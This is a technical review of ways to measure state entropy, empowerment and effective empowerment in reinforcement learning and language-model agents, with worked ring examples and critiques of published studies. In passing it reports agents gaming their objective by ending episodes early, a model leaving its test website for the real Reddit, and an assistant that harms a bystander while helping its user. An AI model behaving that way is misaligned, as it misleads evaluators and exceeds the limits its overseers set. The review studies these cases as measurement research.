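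Another safeguard is to compare the trained agent with a random agent over the same number of steps, rather than with the theoretical maximum. If both visit the 1,024 states evenly, both estimates are 5.94 bits after 64 steps, and the false narrowing disappears. But so few steps limit both estimates, which can hide real narrowing. If training had confined the agent to 128 equally visited states, the true narrowing would be 3 bits, but the measured narrowing after 64 steps would be only 0.39 bits.

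### Continuous states

Positions, speeds and joint angles rarely repeat exactly, so counting them requires bins. Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances instead, since recorded states lie close together where an agent spends much of its time. For each of the N recorded states, the evaluator finds the distance rᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour and computes

h ≈ (1/N) Σ log₂(N V rᵢᵈ / k) + c

where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π in a plane). A ball of radius rᵢ around state i contains about k of the N points, so the density there is roughly k/(N V rᵢᵈ), and the formula averages the negative logarithm of that density. The constant c = log₂ k − ψ(k)/ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function, removes a systematic error. It is 0.83 bits for k = 1 and 0.25 bits for k = 3. Kozachenko and Leonenko devised the original version, for k = 1.

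If a robot in a corridor shrinks all its movements to a quarter of their former range, every distance between states falls to a quarter and the entropy estimate falls by 2 bits. The method fails when states repeat exactly, because an agent that stays in one spot produces distances of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Consecutive frames also make the distances too small, because a state's nearest neighbour is often the agent's position a moment earlier. Keeping only every hundredth step, or one state from each of many runs, reduces this error. The evaluator must also decide how many metres count as much as one radian.

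Researchers mostly use these estimators to build rewards, as in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) object in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* that this takes a lot of computation and needs new runs every time the policy changes. These demands matter less to an evaluator, who might measure an agent only a few times during training.

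Another approach is to fit a probability model m to the states and average −log₂ m(x) over them. As with Wentworth's description lengths, the average on fresh data estimates the entropy plus a divergence, so it estimates an upper bound on the entropy that is exact only if the model is right. *SMIRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses simple models of this kind. For Tetris, the model gives each cell of the board its own probability of containing a block, and for a simulated human body it gives each joint angle and speed its own normal distribution.

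Simple models can greatly overestimate entropy. Two lamps that always switch on and off together have 1 bit of entropy if each is on half the time, but a model that treats them as independent gives 2 bits. Suppose a delivery robot shuttles between two 1-metre charging bays at opposite ends of a 100-metre corridor. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in either bay, its differential entropy is 1 bit, but a single normal distribution fitted to its positions gives 7.7 bits. The same method gives only 6.9 bits for a robot that roams the whole corridor evenly. Comparing two agents this way means subtracting one upper bound from another, so the estimated difference can be too high or too low.

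Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, fit mixtures of normal distributions, which can represent separate clusters like the two bays. They also split the entropy of states pooled over several policies into the policies' average entropy and their average divergence from the pool. On the ring, pooling the long-run visits of the goal-seeker and the circler gives an entropy of 2.22 bits. The policies' average entropy accounts for 1.5 bits, and the difference between the policies accounts for 0.72.

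### Learning to predict the visits

A neural network can also learn where an agent will go. Bolland and colleagues train one to give the discounted distribution of future states x after any state s and action a. This distribution satisfies

d(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(x | s, a) + γ E[d(x | s′, a′)]

where p gives the probability of the next state, and the average E is over the next state s′ and next action a′. For example, the goal-seeker on square 1 steps to square 0 and stays, so all its future visits are to square 0. On square 2 it steps to square 1 first. With γ = ½, that visit has a weight of ½, and the other ½ comes from the distribution already found for square 1.

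Applying the equation repeatedly leads to the one correct solution from any starting guess, so the network can learn from stored single steps and doesn't need complete runs. But the stored steps may come from older versions of the policy. Bolland and colleagues leave out the weights that would correct for this because they add noise, so the learned distribution can partly describe earlier behaviour. Learning also became unstable when γ was close to 1. For evaluation, fresh runs of a frozen agent are safer when a simulator is available.

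Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) describe an agent in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* that adds its record of past state visits to a learned prediction of its future visits. The sum gives an expected distribution of state visits over the whole run, and the agent picks the action for which this distribution has the highest entropy.

### Raising state entropy on purpose

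Hazan and colleagues' training method builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates the occupancy distribution of the current mixture and gives higher rewards to states the mixture visits less often. It then trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture. In each run, the agent picks one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks against a baseline agent that acts at random. For MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, they divided position and speed into a grid of 90 cells, so the maximum entropy was 6.5 bits. For a swinging pendulum they used 64 cells, for a maximum of 6 bits. In each task the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds, and its state entropy rose steadily.

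The third task, a four-legged robot called Ant, is an example of how short records limit entropy estimates in real experiments. Hazan and colleagues reduced the robot's 29 state variables to seven and divided those into bins, giving about 194 million cells. An even spread over these cells would have an entropy of 27.5 bits. But they estimated occupancy from ten runs of 10,000 steps, and an entropy calculated from counts over 100,000 steps can't exceed 16.6 bits. The random baseline had the same number of runs and steps, so the comparison between the two agents is fair, but the absolute figures don't measure how close either comes to an even spread.

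Jain and colleagues measured state entropy within single runs and found it was 20–50% higher for their agent than for Hazan and colleagues' method. In two mazes made of rooms, their agent covered every square in a run, whereas the earlier method covered about 50–60%. With two simulated robot arms, their agent covered close to 90% of the locations, compared with about 50% and 40% for the earlier method. Measuring within single runs favours Jain and colleagues' agent, because Hazan and colleagues aimed for an even spread over many runs, not within each one. Still, the results support Mutti and colleagues' point that covering every room in a single run takes memory.

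### Agents that seek familiar states

Berseth and colleagues instead rewarded agents more for visiting familiar states. In their method, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), the agent fits a density model to the states it has seen so far in the current episode. Its reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that state. The agent receives no reward for the task.

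In Tetris, pieces keep arriving and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, without losing a game, because a nearly empty board is the easiest state to keep familiar. In two scenarios of the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it. Agents that sought novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

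Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable, because disruptive events keep producing new states whatever the agent does. In a stable environment, little changes unless the agent changes it. To tell the two apart, they trained a SMiRL agent and an agent that seeks novelty using random network distillation, then compared each one's state entropy with that of a random agent. The table gives five of their nine environments. A negative sum means the environment is unstable.

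| Environment | Novelty-seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Assault* | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In *Tetris*, a random agent visits nearly as wide a variety of states as an agent trained to seek variety, and only skilled play reduces that variety. In *Berzerk*, a random agent visits almost as narrow a range of states as the agent trained to narrow it. The size of the numbers depends on how each game encodes its states, so comparisons between rows mean little. The sum can also mislead, since *Gravitar* counts as stable even though SMiRL reduced its entropy by 26.5. In *River Raid*, the SMiRL agent ended up with more entropy than the random one, which suggests that its training failed.

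Narrowing is therefore better evidence of skill in an unstable environment than in a stable one. An agent that stands still in an empty maze has the lowest possible state entropy and needs no skill, but an agent that stood still on the pedestal would soon fall. Running an idle agent in the same environment is an easy way to check which case applies.

Agents can also lower their measured entropy by ending episodes early. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode begins in a familiar state. In Tetris, they could get low entropy by stacking pieces in a single tower and losing quickly. Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invulnerable and let the Tetris episode continue after a loss. Early death can also mislead an evaluator who stops recording when the agent fails, because an agent that dies after ten steps can show at most 3.3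 bits of entropy, while one that survives for 500 steps can show up to 9.

A short window can also miss narrowing that takes time. In a simulated haunted house, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed in every episode. SMiRL agents with an added exploration bonus learned to search for the doors. They met more surprising states early on and far fewer later, so measuring only the first part of the episode would have shown them visiting a wider range of states.

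### Choosing which way to push

An agent that only seeks familiarity does badly in a stable world, and one that only seeks novelty does badly in an unstable one. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between the two objectives at the start of each episode. After the episode, it receives the score

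f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of its states and H_random is the average for a random agent in the same environment. A standard rule for repeated choices then favours whichever objective has scored higher, while occasionally trying the other.

In a maze, the agent that minimised surprise stood still, while the one that maximised it found the goal. The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris, where it survived. In a third game, butterflies move at random until the player catches them. The adaptive agent's behaviour there depended on how much a random agent would have narrowed the states. On a large map, a random agent catches few butterflies, so catching them greatly reduces entropy, and the adaptive agent caught more than half without any reward for doing so. On a small map, a random agent catches most of them by accident,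 and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them.

A large departure from a random agent's entropy shows that the choice of actions matters, but it doesn't show that the agent is using what it observes. The agent that stands still in the maze also departs from the random agent's entropy, and it responds to nothing. Hugessen and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong when they reason that such a departure must come from control because a random agent cannot respond to what it observes.

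A smaller problem is that dividing by H_random can make the percentage depend on the units of measurement. This happens with images from the Atari game *Freeway*, to which they fitted normal distributions. Most of their other environments avoid it because they are maps of yes-or-no cells, in which zero entropy has a definite meaning. For the robot in the 8-metre corridor, a change of 1 bit is a third of the entropy if position is measured in metres, but about a tenth if it is measured in centimetres.

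### Varied behaviour that looks purposeful

Some agents look purposeful even though they aim only at variety. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep as many future paths open as possible, and to use them. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent maximises the discounted sum, over future steps, of

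α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)

where α and β set the importance of each kind of entropy. This isn't the entropy of the occupancy distribution, because it measures the variety available at each step. A dead agent has no variety left, so the agent avoids dying without any separate reward for survival.

In one test, the agent lived in four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used a unit of energy, and the agent died if it ran out. With enough energy, it wandered through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no randomness. An observer who saw only these low-energy periods would probably conclude that the agent's goal was food. An agent that was actually rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and a random walker starved before exploring much of the rooms.

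Other tests showed similar contrasts. In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse that sought variety lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. An agent balancing a pole on a cart swung the pole from side to side when it sought variety, but held it nearly upright when rewarded for survival. To make the comparisons fair, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added enough random actions to the rewarded agents to match their lifetimes to those of the variety-seeking agents.

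A skilled agent can show negative narrowing relative to a random one, as in the long corridor, but here the reason is that the random agent starves. The measurement also depends on the length of the window, because the agent that seeks variety visits a narrow range of states over the few steps it takes to reach food but a wide range over its lifetime.

### Agents trained on ordinary rewards

Few experiments seem to have tracked state entropy as agents train on ordinary rewards, such as points in a game. Most work uses state entropy as a training objective. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) describes maximising it as the standard way to formulate exploration, and *SEMDICE* (2025) uses it to compare exploration methods before the agent has any task.

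Hugessen and colleagues come closest to the missing measurement, because they included agents trained on the game score as a baseline. They plotted the average surprise of each agent's states over 10 million steps of training in simplified versions of five Atari games. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, the agents trained on the score ended up with about the same entropy as random agents. An agent can therefore learn to score points without any narrowing that this estimator can detect, which is a serious problem for detecting optimisation from narrowing alone. But the estimator treats every cell of the screen as independent, so it could have missed narrowing that consists of coordinated patterns.

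Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, measured state entropy in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They compared adults, children and several kinds of agent, including 13 agents trained on a reward designed for the game. In every group, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off. But their counts include all episodes since the start of training, so they measure how much an agent has ever explored and barely show current narrowing. Suppose an agent visits 1,024 states evenly for the first half of its training and stays in one of them for the second half. Its cumulative entropy at the end is about 6 bits, although its present entropy is 0.

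Studies of language models often report something other than the entropy of visited states. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) found that action entropy, measured over the next token, fell steadily as models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reports that "state entropy" fell late in training on two tasks while the reward rose, but it uses the term for the spread of possible next steps from a given state, which is zero for the agent circling the ring.

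Low entropy can also be a symptom of failure. Dupty and colleagues describe language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to do household tasks in a text game. The agents repeated an invalid action until they ran out of steps, or went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. A count of their observations would show strong narrowing, even though they made no progress. To discourage this, Dupty and colleagues penalise any step that produces an observation the agent has already had in that episode.

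A narrow agent may therefore be skilled, idle or stuck, and even a precise entropy estimate doesn't show which. Entropy also doesn't predict success among agents that explore. Bolland and colleagues trained agents to explore grid mazes without a reward, and found that policies with nearly the same state entropy could differ greatly in how often they reached the goal.

To track narrowing over training, an evaluator could save copies of the agent at regular intervals, freeze each one and collect fresh runs of equal length. *SEMDICE* similarly collects 30,000 states from each frozen copy for its pictures of where agents go. Collecting the same amount of data from a random agent and an idle one would show how much of any fall in entropy needs explaining.

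## Measuring how far actions steer what follows

An evaluator can calculate state entropy from the states alone, but a record of behaviour usually includes the agent's actions too, and these can help show whether the agent influenced its surroundings or was moved by them. A goal-seeker on the ordinary ring and a random walker on the tilted one visit the same squares, but the choice of action makes a difference only on the ordinary ring. Two measures express this influence in bits. *Empowerment* is the most information an agent's actions could carry about later states. *Effective empowerment* is the information they carry under the policy the agent follows.

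### What an agent could influence

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how many options an agent has. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. For a state s, the definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. Information theorists call this maximum a *channel capacity*. They use it to find how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, and here the actions are the messages sent and the later states are the messages received. For several steps, A is a whole sequence of actions chosen in advance, and S′ is the state after the last one.

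If every action has only one possible outcome, the mutual information is the entropy of S′. It is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. From any square of the ring, an agent can reach three squares in one step, five in two steps and all eight in four. Its empowerment is therefore 1.58 bits for one step, 2.32 for two and 3 for four. On the tilted ring, empowerment is 0 for any number of steps because every action leads to the same square.

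Like narrowing, empowerment depends on the state description. If the evaluator records only the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, an agent on square 0 can reach two pairs in one step, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The starting state also has to be known. On an ordinary ring, an agent that is equally likely to start on any square is equally likely to end up on any square, whether it goes left, stays or goes right. An evaluator who pooled all the squares before calculating would therefore get 0 bits.

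When outcomes involve chance, counting reachable states is not enough. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the action probabilities step by step:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, compute the divergence between the distribution of next states after that action and the distribution averaged over all actions.
3. Multiply the action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
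4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average divergence, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops rising.

Suppose a wall blocks the way left from square 3, so that "left" and "stay" both leave the agent where it is. If the three actions are equally likely, the agent remains on square 3 two thirds of the time. The divergences are 0.58 bits for "left" and "stay" and 1.58 bits for "right", an average of 0.92. The algorithm multiplies the three probabilities by 1.5, 1.5 and 3, then rescales them to ¼, ¼ and ½. The agent is now equally likely to stay or move, the estimate is 1 bit, and further rounds change nothing. Counting the two reachable squares gives the same answer because the outcomes are certain. On an icy ring, where "left" and "right" each fail one time in five and leave the agent in place, the algorithm gives 1.05 bits.

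The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, because the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a separate option. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent with five actions has almost 10 million sequences of ten steps. For continuous states, step 2 also requires an integral, which *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes as taking too much computation to estimate by sampling while a robot is running.

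Empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains in a technical note. The random walker, the goal-seeker, the circler and the two-square cycler all have the same empowerment on every square, because they are on the same ring with the same three actions. Even a goal-seeker that will never leave square 0 has 1.58 bits there. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum aren't a sensible policy either. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, point out that they are typically very random, whereas an agent with a goal mostly picks the actions that lead to it.

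### What an agent's actions do carry

Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the agent's own action probabilities. It is the average, over the states the agent visits, of

I(A; S₊ | s)

where S₊ is a later state. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, chose the name to distinguish it from the maximum. They take S₊ from a random number of steps ahead, with distant steps less likely than near ones. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compare the two measures to hiking. A hiker who climbs to a peak with many trails down has high empowerment there, and one who keeps taking different trails down has high effective empowerment.

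Effective empowerment can never exceed the randomness of the agent's actions. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(A; S₊ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S₊, s) ≤ H(A | s)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, H(A | s) is 0 and so is its effective empowerment. The goal-seeker, the circler and the two-square cycler all score 0. A chess program that always played the same move in each position would also score 0, no matter how many games it won.

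The random walker scores 1.58 bits for the next square, the highest possible score. By this measure alone, it would appear to be the only agent on the ordinary ring that influences anything, even though it is also the only one there that moves without direction.

### A hidden goal changes the result

The goal-seeker's score changes if its goal can vary. Suppose someone picks one of the eight squares at random before each run and tells only the agent. The agent goes there by the shorter way, going right if the two ways are equally long, and stays. The state is still just the agent's square, so the evaluator can't see the goal. The first action is "right" for four of the eight goals, "left" for three and "stay" for one, so its entropy is 1.41 bits. The final square is always the goal, and the goal determines the first action, so the action carries the full 1.41 bits of information about where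 the agent ends up.

The table compares this agent with a random walker on an ordinary ring. In the last row, the later moment is chosen at random, with probability 0.1 for the next step, 0.09 for the one after it, and so on, which corresponds to γ = 0.9.

| Bits the first action carries about | Random walker | Goal-seeker with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| the next square | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| the square two steps on | 0.61 | 1.41 |
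| the square ten steps on | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| the square at a random later moment | 0.08 | 1.41 |

The random walker has more effective empowerment than the goal-seeker over one step, but less over any longer horizon. An evaluator who looks only one step ahead would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

The goal-seeker's figure applies to its first action. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there and scores zero, so an average over a long run would include mostly zeros. To keep the score up, the agent would need a new goal each time it reached the old one.

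The score also depends on what counts as the agent's choice. Ji and colleagues treat the choice as a *skill*, an instruction that the agent follows for the whole run, instead of a single action. If each goal is a skill, the final square identifies which of the eight skills the agent was following, so the same goal-seeker scores 3 bits instead of 1.41.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as the information that an agent's path gives an observer about the agent's hidden goal. The paper proves that this is at most the information that the agent's actions pass to its path, which in turn is at most its empowerment. If the agent's policy is deterministic once its goal is fixed, the first two quantities are equal, so all the information in its actions is information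 about its goal. For an observer who already knows the goal, both are 0.

For the goal-seeker with eight hidden goals, goal revelation over four steps is 3 bits. Empowerment is 6.34 bits, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version counts the whole path, not just its end, and there are 81 different four-step paths on the ring.

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can reach any goal anyone would have. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a robot helps a person who has four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can either let the person move towards the goals or unlock a board of seven useless switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives them eight options (3 bits) per step and an empowerment of 9 bits over three steps. Moving towards the goals gives them only 3.70 bits, so a robot programmed to maximise the person's empowerment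 would unlock the switches.

Goal revelation has a different weakness, because an agent can reveal its goal without achieving it. A faulty goal-seeker that always went to the square opposite its goal would still reveal 3 bits about its goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in only 58% of them.

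### Information is not always influence

If the goal-seeker's first action is replaced with a random one, the agent corrects its course and still reaches its goal, so the forced action carries no information about the final square. The 1.41 bits came from the hidden goal, which determined both the first action and the destination. The agent's actions together take it to its goal, even though no single action determines where it ends up.

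An action can also carry information about the future without affecting it. A forecaster who announces rain informs people about tomorrow's weather but does not cause it. For this reason, Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what happens when someone sets the action from outside, and accept recorded data only if nothing else could have caused both the action and the result. Estimates of effective empowerment from a log require neither condition. If the agent knows something that the recorded state leaves out, part of its score may reflect good prediction rather than influence.

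### Estimating effective empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents EELMA, the most thorough attempt to use effective empowerment as an evaluation. EELMA estimates empowerment from records of language models acting over many turns, for example by browsing websites. Counting states fails here because text can describe the same situation in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states.

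EELMA converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, using a language model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It then trains two scoring networks to pick out the observation that actually came later from a batch of later observations, mostly taken from other runs. One network gets only the present observation, and the other also gets the action. This training is called *contrastive* because the networks learn by comparing the true future with false ones.

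After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the true future is given the network's inputs than in the data as a whole. Suppose a random walker on square 3 goes right, and the squares in the batch are spread evenly over the ring. Given only square 3, the chance of square 4 coming next is ⅓, compared with ⅛ overall, so the first score is 1.42 bits. Given the action as well, square 4 is certain, so the second score is 3 bits. The difference, 1.58 bits, is the information the action adds about the next square. EELMA averages these differences over the whole record. It doesn't use rewards or goals, so the tasks act as hidden goals, like the randomly chosen squares on the ring.

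The estimate is the difference between two scores. Each score can be off by an unknown amount, and the errors may not cancel. Some estimates come out negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. In one test that involved logging in to a website, the average for typing wrong passwords was −0.11 bits. Song and colleagues explain this by calling the estimate a lower bound, but errors in the scores can also make it too high.

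They expect the measure to track ability because of a theorem by Myers and colleagues. It assumes that every state is reachable, that rewards are spread evenly at random over the states, and that the agent is more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. For long enough horizons, the square root of effective empowerment is then at most a constant times the agent's average reward. As in the ring example, the proof relies on an action being informative about states far enough ahead only through the goal behind it. The theorem guarantees a minimum reward for agents with high scores, but it doesn't limit how well an agent with a low score can do.

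Ji and colleagues proved a similar result for empowerment itself. In environments with finitely many states, a highly empowered state guarantees some ability to adapt to a new reward, if no kind of reward is favoured over another. They also showed that this guarantee fails in continuous environments, where a state can have unlimited empowerment yet allow almost no adaptation.

### Validation in two games

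Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games small enough for counting to work. In the first, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares containing boxes. In the second, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks have 81 possible arrangements. They collected 800 runs, using GPT-4o-mini for the grid and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the disks, then compared EELMA's estimate for each state with the result of counting. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94.

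The estimates were also plausible. They were very low when immovable boxes enclosed the agent, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than a single stack. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

The counted values, which Song and colleagues call the ground truth, are also estimates. If a state appears only twice in the record, with a different action and a different later state each time, counting gives 1 bit even if the actions had no effect. In one comparison, EELMA's average was 0.149 bits for the grid, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits for the disks, where counting gave 0.295.

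To test how well EELMA handles varied wording, Song and colleagues had a small language model rephrase every observation. Counting then had a root-mean-square error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's errors were only 0.05 and 0.13. However, EELMA's average for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi fell to 0.025 bits, 0.27 below the counted value. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average over the same states, so the figures of 0.13 and 0.27 are incompatible unless the two calculations weighted the states differently. Song and colleagues accept that EELMA performed less well on the Tower of Hanoi and suggest that the rephrasing may have lost some detail.

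They then varied the agents. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 with the disks. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised effective empowerment with the disks from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. Across these variations, agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. Adding boxes or disks lowered both reward and effective empowerment, which fell further below the maximum found by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

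### Comparison with simpler measures

For a more realistic test, Song and colleagues used WebArena, a set of browsing tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests by calling software tools. Four models attempted tasks on four WebArena sites. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. This is weak evidence because each correlation is based on only four models. On the fourth, a shopping site, effective empowerment and reward had no clear relationship.

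The reward in these correlations shrinks the longer the agent takes, and the pattern differs for success rates alone. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded most often, at 17%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but it had the lowest effective empowerment of the three, at 0.39 bits. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.71 bits.

Song and colleagues also pooled the results across sites and compared EELMA with simpler measures computed from the same records. In the table, visitation entropy is discounted state entropy, and the unique-state ratio is higher for agents that rarely repeat a state.

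| Rank correlation with reward | τ-bench (6 points) | WebArena (16 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Length of run | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Effective empowerment has the highest correlation in both columns and is the only measure clearly positive in both. State entropy did worse because the more capable models in τ-bench made fewer distinct tool calls, so visiting a wide range of states was a sign of confusion. This fits the earlier finding that state entropy alone can't distinguish skilled agents from stuck or erratic ones.

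However, there are too few data points to settle whether effective empowerment is related to reward. If the two were unrelated, 16 independent points would still give a correlation of at least 0.39 in either direction about one time in seven, and six points would give one of at least 0.71 about as often. The points are also not independent, because each model appears several times.

The six τ-bench points come from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each tested on airline and retail tasks. Effective empowerment ranked the models correctly on the airline tasks but in reverse order on the retail tasks. The pooled correlation of 0.71 is therefore largely due to the difference between the two kinds of task, and provides little evidence about whether the measure can tell a better model from a worse one.

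### Where the scores mislead

The retail tasks were so hard that the models completed only 3–7% of them. The smaller models invented tool calls, and each invalid call produced its own error message. The choice of call therefore carried information about what came next, and effective empowerment was high. As with the random walker, the actions varied and had distinct immediate results but did not advance the task.

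A different problem arose on the Reddit tasks, where Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but scored about as high on this measure as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. It controlled which pages it visited, but they were irrelevant to its task. Its high score is an error if the aim is to predict task success. The score could be a useful warning that an agent is acting outside its intended limits, though a list of the addresses it visited would show this more directly.

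On the shopping site, agents had to answer questions such as what the price range of a certain printer was. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble with the reasoning rather than with reaching the right page. Effective empowerment was already fairly high on this site, and it doesn't measure whether an agent draws the right conclusion from what it finds.

The language models they tested are all old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The newest is o3, from 2025. None of the three OpenAI models succeeded in more than about 17% of tasks on any WebArena site, so the results don't show how the measure behaves among agents that succeed most of the time. There is reason for caution about such agents, because the randomness of an agent's actions limits its score. If an expert agent always takes the best action, its score is limited by how much its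 tasks require different actions.

### Newer uses

Later work seems to have applied effective empowerment to gridworlds and simulated robots, not to newer language models. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) used an adapted EELMA as a baseline in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They wanted to estimate empowerment itself, which is a maximum over policies, from recorded data without running the agent again. They warn that the current policy's effective empowerment can be far below that maximum. Their method uses the recorded data to learn where each of several skills would lead, and trains a new policy with those skills to make its futures as easy to tell apart as possible. The effective empowerment of this new policy is their estimate of the maximum. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing empowerment as a measure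 of how good a state is and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is.

Garg and colleagues also identify a problem with continuous states. If a robot has two skills and no randomness, paths a millimetre apart are in theory as distinguishable as paths to opposite ends of a building, so both pairs get the same score. They add a fixed amount of noise to the robot's actions to make nearby paths overlap. The amount of noise then affects the score, much as bin width affects state entropy.

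In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) apply the measure to people affected by an AI assistant. They simulate a user, an assistant trained to increase the user's effective empowerment, and a bystander. They compare the bystander's effective empowerment under this assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27–96% of the gridworlds they generated, depending on the conditions. The rate varied with the assistant's objective even on the same layouts, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

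Yang and colleagues measure the information between a sequence of the bystander's actions and the state at the end of it. Taken literally, this formula can count a reaction as an influence. For example, suppose a ring carries an agent two squares left or right at random, whatever the agent does. If the agent's second action copies the direction of the first movement, its actions carry 1 bit about the final square even though they had no effect on it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by using *directed information*, which counts only how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next state based on the path so far. In this example, the directed information is 0.

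## Telling goal pursuit from cycling

State entropy can be misleading when an agent repeats a loop. Over a long run, the circler, which always goes right, has the same 3 bits as the random walker, so a long loop looks like wandering. The two-square cycler has only 1 bit, close to the goal-seeker's 0, so a short loop looks like reaching a target. Four tests can help an evaluator find loops, but each misses some.

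### Entropy at one moment and over time

An evaluator who knows where each run started can compare an agent's entropy at one late moment with its entropy over a long run. These are 0 and 3 bits for the circler, and almost equal for the random walker. A large gap means that the agent keeps moving in a predictable way.

The gap shrinks if the starting square is unknown or the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a circler goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Ten steps after it leaves a known square, its position has 1.76 bits of entropy. With more steps, the entropy approaches 2 bits rather than 3, because each move takes the agent from an odd square to an even one or back, so only half the squares are possible at any given step.

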